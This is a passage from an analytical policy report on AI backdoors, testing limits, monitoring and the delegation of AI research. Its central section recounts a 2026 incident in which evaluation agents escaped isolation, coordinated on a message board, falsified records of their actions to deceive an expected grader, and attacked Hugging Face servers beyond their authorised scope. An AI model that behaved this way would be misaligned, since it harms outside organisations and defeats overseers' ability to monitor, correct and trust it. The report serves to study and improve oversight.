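If the probability p of a bad recommendation is 1 in 10,000 and testers run 3,000 trials, they have a 74 percent chance of seeing no bad recommendations. A force that then asked the model for 10,000 recommendations a day would get about one bad recommendation a day.

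Testers who see no failures in n trials can also put an upper limit on the failure rate, p. The usual method is to solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the failure rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

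| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

Thirty thousand trials are affordable for software that reads text, and hardly possible for a drone that has to fly each time.

All of this holds only if the trials resemble real use, and a backdoor makes that assumption false. The failure rate is how often the trigger occurs multiplied by how often the model misbehaves when it does. If the trigger never occurs in the tests, the model will pass every trial, whether there are 300 or 30 million.

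Lamerton and Roger's audits are a good illustration. For each model, auditors who didn't know the politician collected 450 answers and found no sign of the loyalty. The formula would put the failure rate below 0.7 percent. When the condition held, the actual rate was about a hundred times higher. (The auditors also repeated each prompt three times, so the answers weren't fully independent.)

Testers are more likely to find hidden behaviour if they try plausible triggers, such as future dates, place names and the names of particular units. The Pentagon's requirement for operational tests under realistic conditions also helps, because those conditions are more likely to include the trigger. But a trigger may combine several details, and 100 dates, 100 places and 100 unit names already give a million combinations. Matsuoka adds that a trigger may depend on the software around the model, such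 as the tools it can use, so tests in a chat window cannot establish how the same model will behave once connected to other systems.

### What the operator sees

Before the trigger occurs, the operator sees a model that works. Months of good recommendations would be a sound reason to trust an ordinary tool, but they don't show how this model will behave once triggered. What the operator sees afterwards depends on the planted behaviour. The cases below are hypothetical, although the second adapts an example from Banerjee and Aarne.

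| Planted behaviour | What the operator sees after the trigger | Does refusing help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends a wrong target | A recommendation that looks like all the others | Yes, if the operator has other evidence that it is wrong |
| A drone ignores vehicles with a certain marking | Nothing | No, because there is nothing to refuse |
| The model writes insecure code for a certain agency | Code that works | Only if a reviewer finds the flaw before anyone installs it |
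| The model produces gibberish | Gibberish | Yes, but the unit loses the use of the model |

The drone that ignores vehicles is the hardest case for a human-judgment requirement because such rules govern the use of force, and here the harm comes from a weapon that does not fire. An operator can still attack the vehicles by other means, but needs another sensor to spot them and some time to act.

An operator's refusal works best when the model recommends a wrong target, but the backdoor stays in the model and will produce another bad recommendation the next time the trigger occurs. If the trigger is local, such as a place name, the first operator to notice can warn the others. If it is a date, every unit with the model faces the problem on the same day, as in the earlier example of 100 units with the same fault.

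Limits on what the model may do still reduce the damage. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated network cannot send secrets out, even if someone has trained it to. A model that can delete files or send messages by itself may do harm before anyone has a recommendation to review.

### Tracing the cause

Suspending a poisoned model stops the immediate harm, but its owner still has to find out how the behaviour got in and which other models have it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping detailed records of training data to help with this. Developers would record the source and date of text from the web, and which model wrote any model-generated text. They would also log every filter and change, and require more than one person to approve changes to a dataset. If an investigator later traced a backdoor to one supplier's data, they could use these records to find which other training runs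 had used it.

Checking the training data can also help detect planted behaviour. Lamerton and Roger had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read random samples of their training conversations and rate how worrying each was. It flagged planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, although more of its warnings were false at that level. Outside auditors who saw only the finished model had found nothing unless they knew the politician's name.

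Real training sets are far larger, and filters are imperfect. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that if a filter caught 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an attacker would have to plant about a thousand times as much, which would still be only about 0.0003 percent of a hypothetical frontier model's training data. They also cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model could not filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. When poisoned text looks innocent, a record of who supplied it may be the only clue.

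A developer could go further by keeping records of training. It could save the model's state at each step, along with the data and settings used, so that an auditor could rerun part of the training and check that the result matched. Anthropic's staff relied on a simpler record of this kind when they returned Mythos Preview to an earlier version. A complete record for a large model would need an enormous amount of storage, and training runs usually can't be repeated exactly because small differences in computation build up. Banerjee and Aarne say both problems need more research, so a buyer cannot yet count on such a record.

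Digital signatures are more practical. The developer signs each saved version of the model, and the buyer regularly checks that the version in use is the one that testers examined. This would detect a different model that an intruder swapped in after the tests, but not a backdoor that was already there when the developer signed.

A signature also would not help much if the person who planted the backdoor controlled the signing. Banerjee and Aarne single out company executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. They recommend that several people approve a model's release, and that someone independently check that the released version matches the approved one.

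## AI agents that attacked outside organisations during company tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its AI agents broke into the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, with tools such as a command line. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, and no customer or operator was using them. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set out to make a model misbehave, and any hacking took place in a simulation.

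Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could redact non-public information. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

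### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI runs the test without the filters that normally block hacking because it wants to know the most a model can do. Each agent is supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

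About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but with fewer safeguards than customers get.

According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness. Some agents had budgets large enough to keep working for days. A persistent agent with an impossible task and plenty of time will probably look for another way to score. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

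### Warnings from May to July

The behaviour began in training. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. The next day an agent searched for the same file on Hugging Face with a user's credential that was already public. By 26 May agents had found a way through the package server to the open internet. Around that time an internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

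A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders then discovered the takeover, took the server offline and closed the security holes they had found. But the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

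METR reports that OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July and that researchers launched new ExploitGym runs with at least tens of thousands of agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### The attack

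Agents regained internet access within hours through a weakness that OpenAI did not know about, and late on 8 July one of them started what became the main message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task.

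The agents could have submitted those flags and earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, but much of what the agents did over the next few days was an attempt to deceive one.

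The agents organised the work among themselves, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Some built easier versions of the programs they had to break into, while others looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions or find out how the scoring worked. Some agents had little budget left, and coordinators recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the other agents useful information.

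The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's production servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in.

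From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack had mostly stopped before anyone at OpenAI knew of it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every major coordinator. METR thinks some outside process killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events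 from its records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day.

### What the agents were pursuing

OpenAI's report describes the attack as reward hacking, in which agents looked for the solutions to their tasks instead of solving them. METR's account differs slightly in giving more weight to the agents' interest in the scorer. Its investigators had software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 showed interest in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or transcripts were the main motive for about 30 percent. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap. However, an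 interest in the scorer does explain why the agents kept going after they had the flags.

On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score. OpenAI searched its training records for the origin of this behaviour and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

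This is the same process as in Anthropic's experiments on models that learned to cheat, but here it was unintended. Only OpenAI has provided evidence for the link to training, because METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that in late July, just before the inquiry began, METR called for independent investigations that would also examine whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour.

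### A failure of isolation or of alignment

Some of the people involved describe the incident mainly as a security failure. OpenAI ran hacking agents without their usual safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and put them within reach of a shared server with unknown vulnerabilities. The agents also used a computer that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, as a staging post. Modal's technology chief, quoted in Willison (2026), says the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

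An OpenAI experiment supports this view. After the incident, the company measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. So the same model may be much safer when a customer uses it than it was in the test.

The holes in the network explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of agents then attacked another company. Each agent's instructions were to use one specific weakness in one program, and the agents' reasoning shows that they understood this. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway, because its task was impossible and its peers were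 doing it.

A few agents behaved differently in the same conditions. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for permission. A third vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. These cases make it harder to blame everything on the set-up. They also show how weak the restraint was, since the agent that vetoed the email had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out the first way in. No agent in METR's transcripts alerted a human, and only a handful considered it.

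Part of the explanation may be that the agents were following requests from other agents, as OpenAI had trained them to do with an approved collaboration tool. But a model that follows instructions from anyone who posts on a message board is still misaligned, even without malice. OpenAI also calls the behaviour misaligned, but stresses that it took a rare combination of circumstances to produce it.

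The attack probably required both agents that went beyond their task and a test environment that failed to contain them. A sealed environment would have contained the agents whatever their goals, so isolation is worth fixing to prevent harm even if the deeper fault was in training. But it may be hard to fix completely. When OpenAI later had teams of agents attack its rebuilt defences, the agents again found unknown flaws and reached the live internet.

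### Incidents at other stages and other companies

Hugging Face was the largest of several cases. Pistillo and colleagues write that the real-world incidents of 2026 involved all the leading AI companies and that every one of them originated in internal deployment. They use that term broadly, since the Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation. It is more informative to separate the stages:

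| Incident | When | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent uses a stranger's Hugging Face credential | 13 May | Training |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Evaluation |
| OpenAI agents take over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | 19 July | Evaluation |
| Claude models gain unauthorised access to real computer systems | Summer | Evaluation |
| OpenAI agents exceed their instructions on US government websites | Summer | Internal deployment, in the broad sense |
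| An OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | September | Training |

The government cases were milder. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found and used developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Other agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

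The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number is not a measure of severity, but it suggests that the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. METR mentions that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

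Pistillo and colleagues class these incidents as bounded loss of control, the middle degree on the scale from *The Loss of Control Playbook*. This seems a little high for the Hugging Face incident. The agents stole data and credentials, but nobody has reported great damage or suffering. The label fits better if we consider what the agents could have done with their access. For example, one agent noticed it had a key that would let it delete running Hugging Face machines, and decided not to use it.

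### How quickly people responded

OpenAI's technical report gives times for most of the key events. Agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the attack came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days later. Even then it concerned something else, because agents in a different evaluation had begun to break into OpenAI's own systems. The afternoon went as follows:

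| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that hosts the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the hacking challenge they had been set |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

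The first attempt to stop the runs came five and a half hours after the alert. This delay was much shorter than the eight days before it, but still long given how fast the agents worked. On 11 and 12 July, agents had gone from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of its machines in less than 13 hours.

In the hours that followed, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. These measures could work because the agents were still running on OpenAI's computers and depended on them.

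OpenAI has since set itself stricter rules. Software is to read the reasoning and actions of agents in training and evaluation, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. If the staff on call cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 19 July, these rules would have led to a pause by about 13:00, before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

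That claim is plausible because these agents reasoned openly. They put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, and METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small trials. Yet they made no apparent effort to disguise their chains of thought, where many described the cheating in plain words. A monitor that read the reasoning would have detected the cheating easily, but it would have more difficulty with a model that had learned to reason less openly.

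### The pauses in training

On 25 July OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with any models derived from it. In September it suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Condon counted this as the second halt in three months.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began. The pause therefore began around 20 September, before OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites, which fits the explanation that the configuration error caused it. The pause and the disclosure were easy to connect because the public learned of the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after the disclosure.

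During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access from its training environments and had its own agents try to escape from them. It resumed training after repairing the flaws they found. OpenAI decided on both pauses itself and expects that it will have to pause again. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, adds that containment matters more during development than after release because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

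### Where a person could have said no

A requirement for human judgment at the point of use could not have applied in the Hugging Face case, because the harm occurred before any fielded system had produced an output for someone to approve. Even if the agents had been the Pentagon's, Directive 3000.09 would not have covered them, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities.

People at OpenAI nonetheless made several decisions that could have prevented or shortened the attack, and the same four conditions help explain why they didn't. On 27 June, two weeks before the harm, the staff on call could have stopped the run. They knew that agents were using the package server as a message board, but they seem not to have understood what this meant. The decision to restart on 7 July was probably the best opportunity. Refusing would have prevented the agents that attacked Hugging Face from running,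 though the model would still have had the habits it learned in training. By then responders had evidence of a full takeover of the server, but the leaders above them did not know the significance of the agents' messages. The decision on 19 July stopped the agents, but it came too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

People had the authority to refuse each time, but the evidence was again inadequate or didn't reach the right person. In a targeting cell, the operator may see only what the system shows. At OpenAI, transcripts and server logs contained the evidence, but hardly anyone was looking at them, which is normal at companies where people review only a tiny share of what agents do.

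Requiring a person to approve every step would not have been practical. Messages on the board alone averaged about one every six seconds for five days, and they were a small part of what the agents did. OpenAI offers customers a compromise in which a second model examines risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face transcripts that OpenAI tested.

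A person who relies on such a filter can judge only what it passes on. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

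## AI agents that help build their successors

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, but most agents inside AI companies do ordinary work, much of which goes into the next model. They write training code, prepare data, run experiments and check results. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of this kind of internal deployment.

Stix and colleagues' April 2025 report for Apollo Research was mostly about the future. They expected companies to give their best models to their own staff first, because AI researchers are their scarcest labour and a company that automated AI research could pull further ahead of its rivals. An internal model might have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, and more access to code and computers. They found that most legal definitions of deployment could be read to include internal use.

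Nineteen months later, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo and colleagues, describes the process as well under way. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents. Companies first delegate the work itself, then its review, and eventually the decisions about what to study and what to release. Both reports warn that a company could unknowingly delegate research to a misaligned model, which would then shape later models.

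### How a fault could pass to the next model

Suppose a company has trained a model, A, that pursues high scores by any method that works. The company's tests don't reveal this, and the company uses A to help build the next model, B.

Nothing so far is far-fetched. Standard alignment evaluations could not pick out the reward seeker that Anthropic's researchers had trained on purpose, and the agents behind the 2026 attacks were misbehaving while their developers used them. A could then affect B in several ways:

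- If A writes or filters training data, it could fill B's examples with solutions that pass tests without doing the task.
- If A writes code, it could plant a backdoor or weaken a monitoring tool.
- If A supplies rewards by grading B's answers, it could give high marks to answers like its own.
- If A builds or summarises evaluations, it could make them easy to pass or describe a worrying result as harmless. This wouldn't make B misaligned, but it would hide the fault if B had one.

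Companies have publicly described using their models for all four jobs, but there is much less evidence that a model has done any of them badly on purpose. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the model that had learned to cheat wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an OpenAI incident report on covert underperformance in safety research, but they cite no case in which such work changed a successor's goals.

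*AI Behind Closed Doors* focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues its own goals. But A could also cause a fault in B without scheming. If A carelessly builds training environments with loopholes, B will learn to exploit them, whatever A's goals are. This seems more likely than sabotage, since it needs no hidden plan. It is probably also easier to catch, because A isn't concealing anything.

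In the last step, B is misaligned after training, the evaluations don't detect the misalignment, and the company puts B to work on a third model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle" and warn that each misaligned successor would be more capable than the one before. They label their diagram of the cycle "Illustrative", and there seems to be no public record of a model that inherited misalignment this way.

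### Whether faults would accumulate

A fault could pass from one model to the next without setting off a cycle that gets worse and worse. A simple calculation shows what the difference depends on. Let f(n) be the chance that the nth model in a series is misaligned, p the chance that a misaligned model passes its fault on, and q the chance that a model picks up a fault from its own training. Then:

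f(n + 1) = p × f(n) + (1 − p × f(n)) × q

If q is 5 percent and the first model has no predecessor to inherit from, the results are:

| Chance that a fault passes on (p) | First model | Third model | Fifth model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 12.9% | 18.7% | 34.5% |

These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured p. But the table shows that the risk depends heavily on how often developers stop faults from being inherited. If they stop half of all inherited faults, inheritance roughly doubles the risk, which then levels off. If they stop only a tenth, the risk eventually rises about sevenfold. The calculation also omits capability, which matters because a 9 percent risk may be tolerable in a model that drafts code but not in one that runs a research programme.

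### How much of the research agents do

Companies now publish figures on this, but each figure measures something different:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase | November 2026 | Accepted code, whether important or trivial |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | August 2026 | Work where Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises |
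| OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday | November 2026 | Agents' running time, in units of eight hours |

Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure is based on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). Work that Claude "leads" is rated AL4. Anthropic rated its own work from internal records such as Slack messages. More than 90 percent of the work reached at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work measured was fully autonomous, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

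By definition, a person still supervises and approves work that Claude leads, so Pistillo and colleagues overstate the 26 percent figure when they write in their summary that it means companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions such as safety assessments. They say later that people still make the major go or no-go decisions.

In September, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human research day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments, so an agent that works for eight hours and fails still adds one workday. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that in October, agents succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that would take a person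 two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Agents handled 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae gives the figure of 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, which is not quite the same as per human workday.

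It also asked researchers who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pre-training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. The post-training answers are mildly reassuring because post-training includes the reinforcement learning that does much to shape what a model pursues, though a model can still implement a person's idea badly.

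Companies also have a strong reason to delegate more. Anthropic says that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for people. The effect of speeding up only the rest follows from Amdahl's law:

Speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Here w is the share of time spent waiting and s is how many times faster the agent becomes. If w is 0.8, an agent that works ten times as fast finishes the session only about 1.2 times as fast. Removing the waiting without speeding up the agent makes the session five times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and review is also where a person might notice a fault.

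### How much of it people read

Anthropic's automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the rate as one to two flags per thousand transcripts, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. The total number of transcripts is therefore between:

100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million a week

100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million a week

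People read 50 of the 50 to 100 million transcripts, which is one in every one to two million, or 0.00005 to 0.0001 percent. This estimate relies on Anthropic's own reports and covers only its most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. OpenAI's disclosures imply that it escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' sessions for review.

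The tiny share isn't a serious flaw by itself, because the 50 cases are the ones the automated system ranks highest. Anthropic also says that a separate monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. If these filters work well, the 50 cases could include most of the serious ones.

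It is hard to say how well the monitor, the automated review and the human review work together. If the monitor flags 90 percent of serious faults, the automated review passes half of those to a person, and the person recognises 80 percent of what arrives, the chance of catching a given serious fault is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36 percent. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the automated summaries or the human review. The monitors are also AI models, so they may have the same blind spots as the agents they monitor. OpenAI's agents have sometimes launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

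Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole chain of monitors and human reviewers by planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both. American airports do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto baggage screeners' displays. People may be more alert when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how well reviewers usually perform.

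Monitoring is better at catching a break-in than a fault that an agent passes on to its successor. An agent that steals a password does something recognisably wrong at a particular moment, whereas one that grades a million answers slightly too generously may produce no transcript that looks alarming. Speed matters less for an inherited fault, because training a successor takes much longer than a break-in. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. That delay is dangerous during an attack but would hardly matter for a fault in training data, provided that somebody noticed the fault.

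### What METR found inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used those models, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR studied the models' capabilities and alignment, and the companies' monitoring. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing.

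"Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications. The finding also concerns agents that escape supervision, but a model could affect its successor while doing its assigned job under full supervision. Still, the finding comes from outsiders who saw internal models, and the Hugging Face attack two months later makes it look well judged.

In its second inspection, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied only Anthropic and how much AI was speeding up research there. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as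 productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

The progress index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. People also remained in charge and used the models mainly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon". It also reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. At that pace, several models could inherit a fault within a few months, before outsiders know that any of them exist.

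Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave a buyer with no way to check the findings.

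### Reasons to doubt the pathway

No one has documented a case of a successor inheriting a fault from a model that helped build it, although companies have used models in their research for several years. This is some evidence that it hasn't happened, though it is limited because such a case would be hard to detect. A successor that inherited a fault might behave identically to one that developed the same fault in its own training, and an investigator would need detailed records to tell them apart.

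OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people make the main decisions, including setting research priorities, judging which results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor autonomously, and may never do so. Pistillo and colleagues claim that companies expect to hand AI development over to AI completely, with no human involvement, in 2027 or 2028. But OpenAI's stated goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

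Agents can also help stop faults from passing to their successors. They do safety research as well as capabilities research, and could find loopholes in training environments faster than people can. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of all its research computing to safety, but about 12 percent of the computing used by AI-driven research. More automation could reduce the risk if this work makes inherited faults easier to catch and the agents doing the safety research are themselves sound.

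Developers rate the risk as low in their own reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that it generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR found the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported, because the argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and didn't account for the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before full automation. METR later said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration then taking place, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These criticisms are a reason not to rely much on the low ratings, though they don't show that the risk is high.

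### Models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat AI models as a potential insider threat, as they already do with trusted people who do harm from within. American policy defines an insider as someone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. This definition doesn't require malice, so it fits a model that has learned the wrong goal. Models already have such access, including on classified military networks. But most insider-threat programmes refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software.

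In experiments, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves. The authors caution that models which do this in contrived tests won't necessarily do it in real use, but they still call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a hypothetical company's safety case with British guidance on insider threats and calls a scheming AI only "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. It notes that the harms that depend on scheming may never occur if an agent has no motivation to scheme.

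The comparison between AI models and employees is most useful as a source of safeguards. Agencies keep checking employees after vetting them, and Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to keep checking a model's reliability after buying and fielding it. They would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and withdraw its access when it behaves suspiciously. Where the comparison fails, it tends to understate the problem. A model at an AI company may help train every copy of its successor, whereas a spy in a ministry can't usually train all the next recruits.

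### What a military operator could know

Suppose model A has learned that graders like confident answers. During model B's training, A grades B's practice summaries and gives the best marks to those that mention no doubts. B learns to leave doubts out, and then writes thousands of sample summaries for training model C. The company sells C to a defence ministry, which uses it to summarise intelligence.

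An officer asks C about a convoy. Six reports describe military trucks and two describe aid vehicles. C's summary mentions only the six, and the officer approves a strike.

The officer decides before the harm occurs, a human-judgment requirement may well apply to the strike, and refusing to approve it would spare the convoy. The problem is again the evidence. The officer could find the omission by opening all eight reports, but the ministry bought C so that officers would not have to read them all.

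Even an officer who found the omission would learn almost nothing about its origin. The reports that companies publish with their models each cover one model at its public release, and don't describe how the company organises its research or how much of that research agents do. If model A was never released, there may be no public report on it. The supplier could trace the fault only if it had recorded which model graded which answers and wrote which examples. Asking another of the supplier's models for a second opinion might not help, because that model may also descend from A.

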